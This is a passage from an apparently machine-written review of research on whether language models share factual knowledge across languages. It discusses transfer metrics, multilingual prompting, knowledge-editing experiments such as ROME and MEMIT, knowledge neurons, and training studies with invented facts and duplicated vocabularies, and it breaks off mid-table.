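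Piratla and colleagues also point to the steady fall in distance as they average more answers. For embeddings, this fall would happen anyway. If the answers in two languages have true averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the expected squared distance between averages of $n$ independent answers is

$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{n}$$

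The second term shrinks as $n$ grows, whether or not the first is zero, so only the distance that remains is informative. Several things make that distance look small. The embeddings of "1986" and "1992" are probably close together, and pooling 11 languages can hide a confident mistake in one of them, such as Korean.

When the model's favourite option differs between the two versions of a question, the MMLU estimate counts only the difference in probability for one option, rather than a full mismatch. For example, if the model chooses option A 60% of the time in the original version and 40% in the mixed version, where it prefers B, the question counts as 0.2 of a mismatch. The share of questions with the same favourite is therefore lower than 95%.

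The questions whose answer is a year give better evidence because they avoid the embeddings. On these questions, accuracy in the query languages rose with the number of answers, and with ten answers the gap was no longer statistically significant in three of the four models shown. But there are only about 70 of these questions, so a gap of several points could easily go undetected.

Random variation also distorts the transfer score, as Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* A model that got every question right on half of its attempts in every language would have no gap between languages. Its transfer score would still be 50%, because a question it got right in Hindi would have an even chance of going wrong in Hebrew. It would score the same if the second attempt were also in Hindi.

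They therefore ask each question ten times per language and fit a line relating the success rate in the other languages to that in the source language. A slope of 1 means the model succeeds equally often in both. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has a transfer score of 53.5% on ECLeKTic, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B scores 61%. The slope is about 0.82 for both, so the larger model is mostly just more reliable in the source language.

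A loss remains after this correction. Averaged over the 20 models tested, the slope on ECLeKTic was 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between those that don't. Maths problems and exam questions, which depend less on matching names, showed no such drop. The slope doesn't show whether the wrong answers are scattered or all the same.

### Weak recall would look the same

Piratla and colleagues argue against the view that knowledge is locked away in one language. Their account rules out the extreme version of that view, in which a model has no access to the fact from another language. But it describes only the model's behaviour, which a weak internal signal could easily produce.

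Suppose the score for Ottawa depends on how strongly the question activates what the model knows about Canada's capital, while Toronto gets a fixed score because it is so often mentioned with Canada:

| Strength of the signal | Score for Ottawa | Score for Toronto | Chance of Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 40% |

At a strength of 0.6, the most likely answer is still right but the answers vary, which Piratla and colleagues would call an unbiased error. At 0.4, the most likely answer is wrong, and the error is biased. Both errors have the same cause, either an unfamiliar name or a question that doesn't make the relation clear. A poor conversion step that makes the Chinese name for Toronto become more likely relative to the one for Ottawa would give the same results.

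This fits their earlier finding that putting the source language's names into the question recovers 60 to 70% of the loss. If names are the main difficulty, uncertainty is more likely a symptom of weak recall than an alternative to it. Exposure to a name doesn't seem to be enough to determine whether models answer correctly, since the number of languages in which a name appears on the web had little relation to the number in which they did. Piratla and colleagues leave the cause of the scatter open, but one of their suggestions is that models learn to hedge because texts in different languages contradict each other.

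### Asking through other languages

If the errors are mostly noise, putting the same question in several languages at once should help. Piratla and colleagues added five translations to each ECLeKTic question and asked for a single answer. They left out translations in the source language's script, so that the original name couldn't slip in as a hint. Their figures give these results:

| Model | Right in both languages | Gap in points | Transfer score |
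|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% → 45.3% | 10.9 → 3.1 | 67% → 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3% → 55.6% | 8.8 → 3.2 | 76% → 83% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% → 54.8% | 6.0 → 3.4 | 79% → 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0% → 32.5% | 3.8 → −1.7 | 72% → 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7% → 35.7% | 13.4 → 8.5 | 53% → 69% |

The highlighted 12-point gain is DeepSeek-R1's increase in the share of questions it answered correctly in both languages. The other models gained 3.5 to 5.1 points. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better still (36.2%) when it translated the question into English before answering.

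Five translations also give the model five more spellings of the name, any of which it might recognise, so the gains may not come from cancelling noise. The benefit also depended on where the fact came from. A smaller comparison used Hebrew and Indonesian to represent languages with less text. When both the source and query languages were from this group, adding translations lowered GPT-5's share of questions right in both languages from 46.6% to 31.0%. These subsets are small, but noise alone wouldn't explain why translations make things worse. The tests also used the dataset's own checked translations, which ordinary users don't have.

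Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, compared repeated attempts in one language with attempts in many. Besides ECLeKTic, they used CLIKE, a set of general facts in 13 languages. Instead of adding translations, they had the model translate the question itself, answer it in the new language and translate the answer back:

| Method | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
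|---|---|---|
| Direct answer in the query language | 54.6% | 38.4% |
| Reasoning first, in the query language | 62.1% | 44.6% |
| Going through English | 66.2% | 47.6% |
| Going through a language chosen for the fact's likely origin | 70.4% | 53.1% |
| Majority vote across all the languages | 72.3% | 53.4% |

Choosing a language by the fact's origin works in a single attempt. When asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree, the model went through English and incorrectly named the University of Buenos Aires. When it could choose the language, it went through Spanish and correctly named the National University of La Plata. The wrong answer was the best-known university that fit the question, just as Toronto is the best-known city when the question is Canada's capital.

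A majority vote over 13 attempts in the query language is the most direct check on the uncertainty account. It scored 61.2% on CLIKE, far below the 72.3% for voting across languages. Its gain over a single attempt is less clear, because the attempts are described in two ways. The results table labels them as reasoning, and a single reasoning attempt scored 62.1%, so voting would have gained nothing. The list of prompts groups them with direct answers, which would put the gain at about 7 points.

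Measuring how often the right answer appears at least once in 13 attempts avoids this ambiguity. The right answer appeared for 63.6% of CLIKE questions in Chinese when every attempt stayed in Chinese, and for 80.1% when the attempts used different languages. In English, the difference was only 3 points. If the right answer had even a 20% chance on each attempt in Chinese, it would be missing from all 13 only about 5% of the time. So for a sizeable share of the questions, the model hardly ever gives the right answer in Chinese, although it can produce it through another language. This is hard to explain as random variation around the right answer. Some of the difference may be luck, since Diskind and colleagues warn that counting any success among many attempts inflates the score.

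The results on ECLeKTic fit the uncertainty account better. Sampling 13 attempts in the query language scored 50.6%, and sampling 13 across languages scored 54.0%. Both used a selection method that can pick a minority answer if its reasoning is better.

Voting across languages also made the model's answers match more often between languages, whether right or wrong. The share of matching pairs on CLIKE rose from 49.8% to 74.1%, while the gain in accuracy alone would have raised it only to 68.1%. Making separate attempts seems to matter, because when the model worked through several languages within one response, it kept its first answer 99% of the time.

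### Does written reasoning narrow the gap?

Models that think before answering can explore several possibilities in a single response. Bajpai and colleagues report that thinking improved transfer in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash on all their tests. They never saw these models translate a whole question into English first. The thinking was usually 15 to 20% longer for questions outside the source language, which suggests that the models used some of it to handle the language.

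Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, tested reasoning on 938 questions about Korean culture and their English translations. They conclude that it helps most in a model's weaker language:

| Model | Korean, without → with reasoning | English, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED-14B | 31.6% → 34.0% | 8.5% → 15.3% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 10.5% → 12.5% | 14.5% → 14.9% |
| EXAONE 4.0-32B | 17.2% → 16.1% | 14.9% → 15.3% |

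The largest gain, in the Korean model HCX SEED-14B, came mostly from declining fewer questions. The model declined to answer 44.9% of the English questions without reasoning and only 0.6% with it. It got 15.4% of the questions it attempted right in both cases. If it had been declining the harder questions, reasoning may still have helped a little. The remaining case is Qwen, whose gap between English and Korean shrank from 4.0 to 2.4 points.

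Thinking in English doesn't remove the gap either. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, studied five open models that nearly always think in English, whatever the language of the question. They used regression to separate out the effects of the model, the source language and how well the model reads the query language. Accuracy was 12 points higher on ECLeKTic and 13 points higher on MultiLoKo when the query language shared a script with the source language. After they accounted for script, neither using a related language nor using the source language itself made a significant difference.

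Researchers tested whether names were the problem by starting the model's thinking with a sentence that gave the key name in the source language. Compared with the same sentence without the name, this raised ECLeKTic accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the question and source languages used different scripts, and by 0.5 points when they used the same script. In Qwen3-235B, the gap between different-script and same-script questions shrank from 6.6 to 4.1 points. So a model may reason in fluent English but use the wrong name, or fail to connect the name with what it knows.

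Bandarkar and colleagues then trained two models to start their thinking by considering which original name a transliterated one might stand for. The few hundred training examples taught this way of reasoning and weren't meant to add the missing facts. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1% to 18.9%, with most of the improvement on questions that crossed scripts.

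## Whether trained models keep one copy of a fact or several

A model that misses an answer often gets it right when the question includes the fact's original name or is asked in another language. The fact must therefore be stored in the weights, but these tests can't show whether there is one copy or several. To find out, researchers change the model's answer in one language and check whether it also changes in the others.

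### Three hypotheses

The model may store a single association between Canada and Ottawa and use it to answer questions in every language. It may instead store separate associations, one learned from English text and one from Chinese, that agree because both texts were right. The storage may also be partly shared. Some facts could be stored once and others several times, or each fact could be spread over many weights, only some of which both languages use.

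The hypotheses predict different results when someone changes the fact through an English prompt:

| Change made in English | One record | Separate records | Partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Ottawa with Toronto | Chinese answer becomes Toronto | Chinese answer stays Ottawa | Chinese answer changes for some facts, or becomes less certain |
| Delete the link to Ottawa | Both languages lose the answer | Only English loses it | Chinese loses some answers, or becomes less certain |

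### How an edit works

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, without retraining it on new text. Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME, in the same paper that traced recall to the last token of the subject. ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory. Inside the MLP, the subject produces a vector $k$, called the key, and $Wk$ is the content that the MLP adds to the residual stream. ROME searches for content $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer, then changes $W$ so that the key retrieves it:

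$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k}, \qquad r = v^* - Wk$$

The matrix $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over a large sample of text. It makes the change smaller along directions that many other keys share.

If the edit uses an English prompt, its effect on the Chinese question depends on the Chinese key $k'$:

$$\Delta W k' = \alpha\, r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

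The Chinese question receives the whole change when $\alpha = 1$ and none of it when $\alpha = 0$. A related method, MEMIT, writes many facts at once across several layers, and AlphaEdit adds a constraint to protect the model's existing knowledge.

### Agreement without sharing

In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) edited facts in models to measure how much languages share stored facts. They built CLIKE, a dataset of about 35,000 general facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, which Diskind and colleagues later used. Their main models were BLOOM, Qwen, Llama-2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters.

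In each language, they chose 500 facts that the model knew and edited the model to replace each correct answer with a wrong one taken from another fact with the same relation, such as someone else's birthplace. They then asked about each fact in every language. They counted a fact as shared with a second language only if the model now answered a question in that language with the same wrong answer, also in that language. They compared this sharing rate with agreement, the proportion of facts known in one language that the model also knew in the other.

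Ifergan and colleagues conclude that consistent answers don't imply a shared representation, especially across scripts. BLOOM had the highest averages between languages with different scripts, with 36% agreement but only 8.4% sharing. Mistral had the highest averages between languages with the same script, with 54.7% agreement and 37.6% sharing.

The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because many edits fail even on other wordings in the same language. For Mistral, edits made with ROME carried over to these shares of questions:

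| Language of the edit | English | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 42% | 10% | 1% |
| French | 70% | 69% | 16% | 2% |
| Russian | 26% | 20% | 52% | 1% |
| Chinese | 3% | 2% | 1% | 35% |

The right baseline for measuring sharing between languages is an edit's success rate in its own language, not 100%. By that standard, French edits spread to English completely. Chinese edits took effect on only 3% of English questions, compared with 35% of Chinese questions, so weak edits alone don't explain the low rate between Chinese and English.

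English edits spread to French less well than French edits spread to English. This may come from the choice of facts, since Mistral had to recall each one only in the language of the edit. It can probably recall most of its French facts in English too, but not most of its English facts in French. Testing only facts that it can recall in both languages would remove this difference between the two sets.

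The sharing rates also depend on the editing method. Ifergan and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on one example of each new fact. Edits made in English succeeded on 98% of the edited prompts, but carried over to only 30% of questions in English and 15% in French. The results of the different methods correlated at 0.87, so they mostly show the same pairs of languages sharing more, but they differ on how much those pairs share.

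In a version of Mistral trained further on Hebrew and English, 10% of edits spread from Hebrew to English and 6% from English to Hebrew. These rates were several times higher than before the extra training, but still low.

### Why script matters so much

Script can affect an edit in two ways. If the subject's name has the same tokens in both languages, the keys are likely to be similar, so the edit applies to both. If the new answer is also spelled the same in both, the model doesn't have to convert it. Both effects can occur even if the model stored the original fact separately for each language.

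The results by type of fact suggest that conversion affects how well edits spread between languages. Edits spread more readily for birth and death years, which need little conversion, than for authors, film directors and cities. They also spread well for continents and other relations with few possible answers, although sports and religions were exceptions. An edit could stop the model from answering "Ottawa" in Chinese without enabling it to produce the new answer. The test would count this as no sharing, so it's important to check whether the model still gives the old answer.

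Qi and colleagues controlled for the names by choosing facts whose subject and object have the same tokens in all the languages tested. They used ROME to insert six false facts into BLOOM-3b in English, such as that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. They then compared the model's scores for the old and new answers. The new answer's share of the combined score was:

| Language | Jobs at Microsoft, before → after | Sandy Bridge by Samsung, before → after |
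|---|---|---|
| English | 5% → 81% | 1% → 60% |
| Spanish | 7% → 88% | 2% → 78% |
| Vietnamese | 1% → 76% | 1% → 91% |
| Hungarian | 5% → 19% | 7% → 40% |
| Greek | 1% → 9% | 7% → 45% |

(Sandy Bridge is a processor design by Intel.)

All six edited facts spread more to Spanish and Vietnamese, which have high RankC scores with English, than to Hungarian and Greek, which have low ones. Since the names were identical, their spelling can't explain the difference. Script can't fully explain it either, because Hungarian uses the Latin alphabet. But BLOOM's training data included Spanish and Vietnamese and not Hungarian or Greek, so the model may have understood the rest of the question less well in those two languages. Six facts are also too few to estimate how often edits spread.

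### What full sharing could add

On average, the four models that Ifergan and colleagues tested answered 27.6% of the facts correctly in their best language and 42.5% in at least one language. If the models could recall in every language the facts they recall in any, accuracy in the best language could rise by about half. The paper's abstract gives the increase as up to 150%, but 42.5% is about 150% of 27.6%, not 150% more. Average accuracy across all 13 languages was 11.8%, so other languages would gain far more.

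These estimates are upper limits. A fact counted as known if the model got it right with any of three wordings, which gives the model up to 39 chances per fact across 13 languages. For a question such as which continent a place is on, some right answers will be lucky guesses.

### Edits in newer models

Edits made in English with newer methods still lose much of their effect in some other languages. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which false facts were edited into Llama-3.1-8B in English. With AlphaEdit, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English and 89.6% in German, but in only 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu.

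These rates are much higher than the cross-script rates for Mistral, but the test is easier because the new answer only has to rank above the old one, not be the model's first choice. The measure also counts cases in which the model already preferred the new answer before the edit, which should be more common in languages where it doesn't know the fact.

To see why edits fail to spread, Verma and colleagues compared the English edit with the one that ROME would make directly in the other language. If $r_1$ is the change for English and $r_2$ the change for Hindi, they split the second into a part along the first and a part at right angles to it, $r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^\perp$. The English edit delivers $\alpha r_1$ to the Hindi question, so the relative squared error is

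$$\frac{\lVert r_2 - \alpha r_1\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_2^\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}$$

The first term measures whether the Hindi question receives the right amount of the English change. The second measures how much of the Hindi change the English edit can't supply, no matter how strongly it is applied.

They then trained the model to give a subject similar internal vectors in different languages, and repeated the ROME edits:

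| Language | $\alpha$, before → after training | New answer preferred, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 72.6% → 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 49.6% → 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 46.7% → 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 33.6% → 39.5% |

The keys became much more alike, but the edits clearly improved only in Urdu and Chinese and got worse in German, so mismatched keys are not the only obstacle. The relative size of the part at right angles, $\lVert r_2^\perp\rVert/\lVert r_1\rVert$, was about 0.9 or higher in nearly every case before and after the training. Even when Verma and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each of 82 facts, this ratio stayed between 0.77 and 0.80.

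The near-right angle between the English and Hindi changes doesn't by itself show that the model stores the fact in different places for the two languages. Each change comes from a separate search for a vector that makes the model produce a particular word, and the Hindi word differs from the English one. Many vectors may also produce the same word, so two searches can end far apart for reasons unrelated to storage. Comparing edits for two English wordings of the same fact would help test this. If those changes are also nearly at right angles, the angle between English and Hindi isn't evidence of separate storage. Verma and colleagues don't conclude that storage is separate, and they note that their results don't rule out shared representations.

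### Chinese and English edits that add up

Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, do infer separate storage from the geometry. They wrote 1,010 false facts in Chinese first, many about Chinese history and literature, and then aligned them with English versions, because most multilingual editing datasets are translations from English. They edited 1,000 facts at a time into four models. For Llama3-8B, they report these shares of correct answer tokens:

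| Method and language of the edit | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| MEMIT, English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| MEMIT, both | 63.2% | 72.7% |
| PMET, Chinese | 41.8% | 19.5% |
| PMET, English | 43.2% | 19.6% |
| PMET, both | 43.2% | 19.9% |

Edits probably spread very little between English and Chinese in this test, in either direction. With MEMIT, the model scored 44.4% in Chinese after English edits and 19.6% in English after Chinese edits. With PMET, another editing method, the scores were nearly the same, at about 43% and 20%. PMET's scores hardly depend on the language of the edit, so it probably changed very little, and its scores are close to what the model gets without a successful edit.

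Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes from the Chinese and English edits and found a cosine similarity of only 0.027 to 0.042. When they edited in both languages at once, the weight change was almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes. They take these results as a sign that the model stores what it knows in each language in separate subspaces.

Both results follow partly from the mathematics of editing. The change for a single fact is a product $r u^\top$, where $u$ depends on the key. The similarity of two such changes is

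$$\cos(\Delta W_1, \Delta W_2) = \cos(r_1, r_2)\,\cos(u_1, u_2)$$

If the two factors are 0.3 and 0.1, their product is 0.03, although neither pair of vectors is completely unrelated. MEMIT's change for a batch of facts is $RK^\top(C + KK^\top)^{-1}$, where the columns of $K$ and $R$ are the keys and the changes for each fact. For a batch in two languages, $RK^\top$ is the Chinese term plus the English term. Unless $KK^\top$ makes up a large part of $C + KK^\top$, the whole change will be close to the sum of the separate changes for any two sets of facts, including two sets in English.

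### Neurons that two languages have in common

Researchers can look for the parts of a model that already store a fact, instead of writing in a new one. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, searched for single neurons that store a fact in both English and Chinese. They used two older multilingual models, m-BERT, which fills in missing words, and m-GPT, which predicts the next word.

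For a prompt such as "The capital of Tanzania is", they raised a neuron's activity step by step from a baseline $w'$ to its actual value $\bar{w}$. The baseline came from a prompt with a word blanked out. They then added up the effects on the probability $F$ of the right answer, Dodoma:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = (\bar{w} - w')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(w' + t(\bar{w}-w')\big)}{\partial w}\,dt$$

The researchers kept the neurons that scored above a threshold set separately for each language. Neurons that passed the threshold for the same fact in both languages were the candidates for storing that fact independently of language.

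To test them, Chen and colleagues suppressed the neurons in one run and boosted them in another. Each time, they divided the average change in the fact's probability by the change for an unrelated fact, and they added the two ratios. If a neuron affected both facts equally, each ratio would be 1 and the score would be 2. The scores were:

| Neurons changed | English, m-BERT | English, m-GPT | Chinese, m-BERT | Chinese, m-GPT |
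|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Found in the other language | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Each language's in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

The neurons common to both languages had a clear effect on the chosen facts in Chinese. In English, they affected unrelated facts almost as much as the chosen ones, and changing each language's neurons in turn worked better. Because the score combines the effects of suppressing and boosting neurons, it doesn't show how much suppression alone lowers the answer's probability.

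The comparison facts also had a different relation from the facts being tested. A neuron that responds to any question about capitals would affect the answer "Dodoma" more than the answer to a question about someone's occupation, so it would pass the test. Showing that a neuron stores Tanzania's capital would require comparing its effect on that answer with its effect on the answers to questions about Kenya's capital, which has the same relation, and Tanzania's official language, which has the same subject.

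The location of these neurons adds to the doubt, because most were in the last one or two layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models encode language-independent facts only there, as high-level features. But in the newer models discussed above, these layers mainly turn content into the words of a particular language, and recall begins much earlier. Goldman and colleagues warn more generally that readings of a model's inner states may be noisy and that editing methods are also far from perfect.

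### A record or a route to it

Suppose a model has one record of Canada's capital in layer 10, which both "Canada" and 加拿大 reach. An edit in layer 5 could make the English name bring up Toronto before the model gets to that record. The English answer would change and the Chinese one wouldn't, which could be mistaken for evidence of two records. Conversely, if the model has two records, an edit in a later layer where the languages have converged could override both, and the new answer would appear in both languages as if there were only one record.

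These mistakes are possible because ROME and similar methods add new content without first finding and removing the old. Verma and colleagues also point out that the layer a method edits may not be the layer where the model stores the fact. An edit that spreads to another language therefore mainly shows that the model uses similar vectors for the two languages at the edited layer, and one that doesn't spread shows only that this particular change didn't reach the other language.

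Even an unedited model can fail to retrieve something it has stored. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had small models play games against themselves in different languages. One game was Nim, which has a known winning strategy. Qwen3-4B and Ministral 3 3B mentioned the strategy far less often, and won far less often, when the game was in Arabic or Hebrew. Most of the remaining mentions came from games in which the model had switched to a Latin script while reasoning. The models had stored the strategy but could seldom retrieve it in Arabic or Hebrew. The same could happen with a fact such as Canada's capital, although a strategy isn't a fact triple.

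Chen and colleagues also found that models can store a fact more than once within a single language. For some pairs of neurons, switching off either one alone hardly changed the answer, but switching off both made it much less probable. They found such pairs in BERT and GPT-2 as well, which aren't multilingual. So if a model can still give the answer in Chinese after the fact is deleted through English, it could be using a second English copy that the Chinese question also reaches.

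French edits in Mistral affected English as much as French, which suggests that languages with the same script share at least a route to many facts. Across scripts, edits spread poorly by the stricter measures, which could mean either that the model keeps separate records or that it reaches one record by separate routes. A deletion test would distinguish these explanations better if it used facts that the model knows in both English and Chinese and removed the answer for every English wording without damaging other facts about the same subject. If the Chinese answer also disappeared, separate records would be hard to defend.

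## Whether learning a fact in one language teaches it in another

Editing a finished model can't show how it learned a fact, because nobody recorded whether its training text named Canada's capital in English, Chinese or both. Researchers who train a model themselves can choose which language each fact appears in, then test the model in the other language. Gaber and colleagues describe a model's knowledge as compartmentalized if a fact learned in Arabic doesn't help it answer in English.

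### Invented facts in known doses

Gaber and colleagues made up 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks." For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short texts per language in the style of adverts, news items and forum replies. The researchers mixed these texts into ordinary web text and trained new models on the result, which was half English and half Arabic or Russian. They spelled each invented name in the script of each language, so the English and Arabic names have no tokens in common.

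The facts are split into 16 groups of 128, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in English and in Arabic. After training, the model answers five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language. The option with the highest probability, adjusted for length, counts as its answer. For Arqous, the options are the stalks of celery, carrots, parsley and spinach.

To measure transfer into language $A$ from language $B$, they fit a line to the accuracy on every fact $f$:

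$$\text{acc}_A(f) = \alpha + \beta_A N_A(f) + \beta_B N_B(f) + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{CL}_{\text{eq}} = 100 \times \frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of exposures in the two languages, and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the fit. A score of 100% means that reading a fact in $B$ helps with questions in $A$ as much as reading it in $A$ does, and 0% means that reading it in $B$ doesn't help at all.

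In an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, the slope $\beta$ for accuracy in English was $4.90 \times 10^{-4}$ per English exposure and $3.12 \times 10^{-6}$ per Arabic exposure. On the fitted line, 1,000 English exposures raise accuracy in English by 49 points and 1,000 Arabic exposures raise it by 0.3 points, so an Arabic exposure has 0.64% of the effect of an English one. Averaging this ratio with the one for the opposite direction gives the model a score of 0.9%. An English–Russian model of the same size scored 1.9%, and an English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9%.

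The 5.9% does not clearly show a gain from scale. The 95% interval around the 0.9% runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, which includes 5.9%. Each score comes from a single training run, and Gaber and colleagues warn against interpreting differences of a few points.

A straight line is also a crude description of how the models learn, because accuracy climbs quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levels off towards 1,000. A logarithmic curve fits better, and with it the English–Arabic scores fall to 0.15% for the small model and 0.09% for the large one. The line roughly compares how much 1,000 exposures in each language add to accuracy, while the curve estimates how many exposures in $A$ have the same effect as one exposure in $B$. Since the first few exposures in $A$ help so much, a handful of them can match even a respectable gain from 1,000 exposures in $B$. Gaber and colleagues prefer the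 line because the curve's parameters can compensate for one another. By either measure, there is almost no transfer between English and Arabic.

Reading a fact in Arabic gave the model at most a small head start in English, or one confined to a few facts. The slope for Arabic averages over all four levels of English exposure, and its 95% interval ends at 3.6 points per 1,000 exposures. This bears on whether the model stores one record of a fact or two. If it had stored the fact about Arqous once, from Arabic text, and needed only a few English exposures to connect the English name with that record, it would have recalled facts with just 20 English exposures much better in English when it had also read them 1,000 times in Arabic.

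### One language in two vocabularies

Arabic differs from English in script, grammar and vocabulary. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English. Token number $t$ in the first copy becomes token $t + 65{,}536$ in the second. The copies have the same words in the same order but share no tokens, so the model starts with no link between "spice" in one copy and "spice" in the other.

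Transfer between the copies was about zero, at −2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the large one (negative values are noise). It was still about zero (−0.1%) when the model got the same web text in both copies.

Differences in grammar or culture can't explain this failure. The model's embeddings, the vectors it looks up for its tokens, show that it learned the structure of English twice and never linked the two versions. Matching tokens in the two copies have a cosine similarity of only 0.012. A single linear map, fitted on 80% of the tokens, aligns the remaining tokens fairly well, with a similarity of 0.56.

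Gaber and colleagues then made matching tokens share part of their embeddings. With 20% of each embedding in common, transfer was 8.6%. With 50%, it rose to 82.7%, and it approached 100% as the embeddings became identical. When matching embeddings started out identical but could change during training, transfer reached 78.6%. They say that training makes the embeddings of matching tokens less similar, but the change was small, since their similarity was still 0.94 at the end.

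The two copies are an extreme case because they share no tokens, not even digits or commas. When they shared the most frequent 0.5% of tokens, which make up 29% of the text, transfer rose to 43.1%. Real languages usually share some tokens, such as numerals, but transfer between English and Arabic was still 0.9%.

### What parallel copies cost

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) used the same method with up to eight copies of English. They measured how well models with 1 million to about 1 billion parameters predict held-out text, not whether they recall facts. A model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach the same error with eight copies as with one. We would expect it to need about eight times as many steps if it had learned each copy entirely separately, from an eighth of the data.

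Even with more training, models with more copies of English levelled off at a higher error, as they would if the copies were competing for the same weights. Howe and Wingate tested this idea by changing what the second vocabulary contained. Predictions in the first vocabulary got worse when the second held English or Russian, but not when it held random tokens. The model apparently uses capacity to learn structure, and random tokens have very little.

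A model can hold all the copies and still learn as fast as a model with one copy if matching tokens start with identical embeddings. Howe and Wingate also duplicated the embeddings of a model trained on one copy and continued training it, and the model recovered within 2% of the original number of steps. Ordinary training from random embeddings doesn't arrive at this solution.

For real languages, Howe and Wingate compared English–Chinese models that had one tokenizer with models that had a separate vocabulary for each language. The single-tokenizer models, with 87 to 620 million parameters, predicted text only slightly better than the others. Howe and Wingate take this as preliminary evidence that small models hardly share anything between languages early in training. But English and Chinese have few tokens in common anyway, so separating the vocabularies doesn't change much, and a model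 that shared content through meaning alone could do so with either setup.

Sharing tokens can even make recall worse. In another experiment, Howe and Wingate trained 35-million-parameter models on facts about roughly 15,000 invented people, deliberately including more facts than a model of this size could easily hold. The facts appeared in biographies, in question-and-answer pairs or in both, all in English. A model trained on biographies alone could complete 83.8% of the facts in them. Adding the question-and-answer pairs lowered this to 51.5% when the formats had separate vocabularies and to 18.8% when they shared one. With so many facts to store, shared tokens made the two formats interfere with each other rather than helping the model share facts between them, even though the facts and the language were the same.

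### Writing Arabic in English words

If separate vocabularies are the obstacle, a common vocabulary should help real languages too. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. The Arabic for "The small boy used a dictionary" becomes "used the boy the small dictionary". When two Arabic words have the same translation, one gets a number, such as "dog1", so that a program can turn the text back into Arabic. The dictionary covers 99.7% of the words in running text, and the program spells out the rest in Latin letters.

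This word-wise translation raised transfer from 0.9% to 12.6% for Arabic and from 1.9% to 23.3% for Russian. 1,000 Arabic exposures now added 8 points to accuracy in English instead of 0.3. The model also predicted English text slightly better, even though it read about 23% fewer Arabic documents because the Arabic texts were longer.

For a fact to transfer, the words have to match in meaning. Transfer was 3.0% when Gaber and colleagues shuffled the dictionary, so that the two languages had the same tokens but unrelated meanings, and −0.3% when they only spelled Arabic in Latin letters. The second control also put the invented names into Latin letters, so similar spelling of the names can't explain the 12.6% transfer.

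But most of the gap remains, and the repairs that worked for two copies of English work much less well here:

| Share of each embedding in common | Two copies of English | English and word-wise Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 82.7% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 12.6% |

Half-shared embeddings restore most of the transfer between the two copies of English but almost none between English and Arabic. Translating only the Arabic words that match a single English token gave 1.6%, even though the shared tokens made up 47% of the English text and 35% of the Arabic. The two copies of English reached 51.7% with the same tokens shared.

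Separate vocabularies are therefore enough to block transfer, though it can still fail without them. Gaber and colleagues attribute the remaining failure to imperfections in the dictionary and real differences between the languages. A larger model doesn't seem to overcome either problem, since the model with 7 billion parameters scored 12.5% with word-wise translation, the same as the small one.

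### Real facts removed from Persian text

Facts about Einstein appear many times and in many contexts in a model's training data, so they may behave differently from facts about invented spices. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* uses real facts instead. It trains an English model further on Persian text after removing those facts from the text to different degrees.

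For each fact, the researchers put the right answer and four similar wrong answers into five Persian sentences and took the candidate with the highest average probability as the model's answer. Random guessing would score 20%, but the English model scored 26.0% before it was trained on any Persian, so 26.0% is a more realistic baseline.

| Persian text used in training | All facts | Facts right in English | Facts wrong in English |
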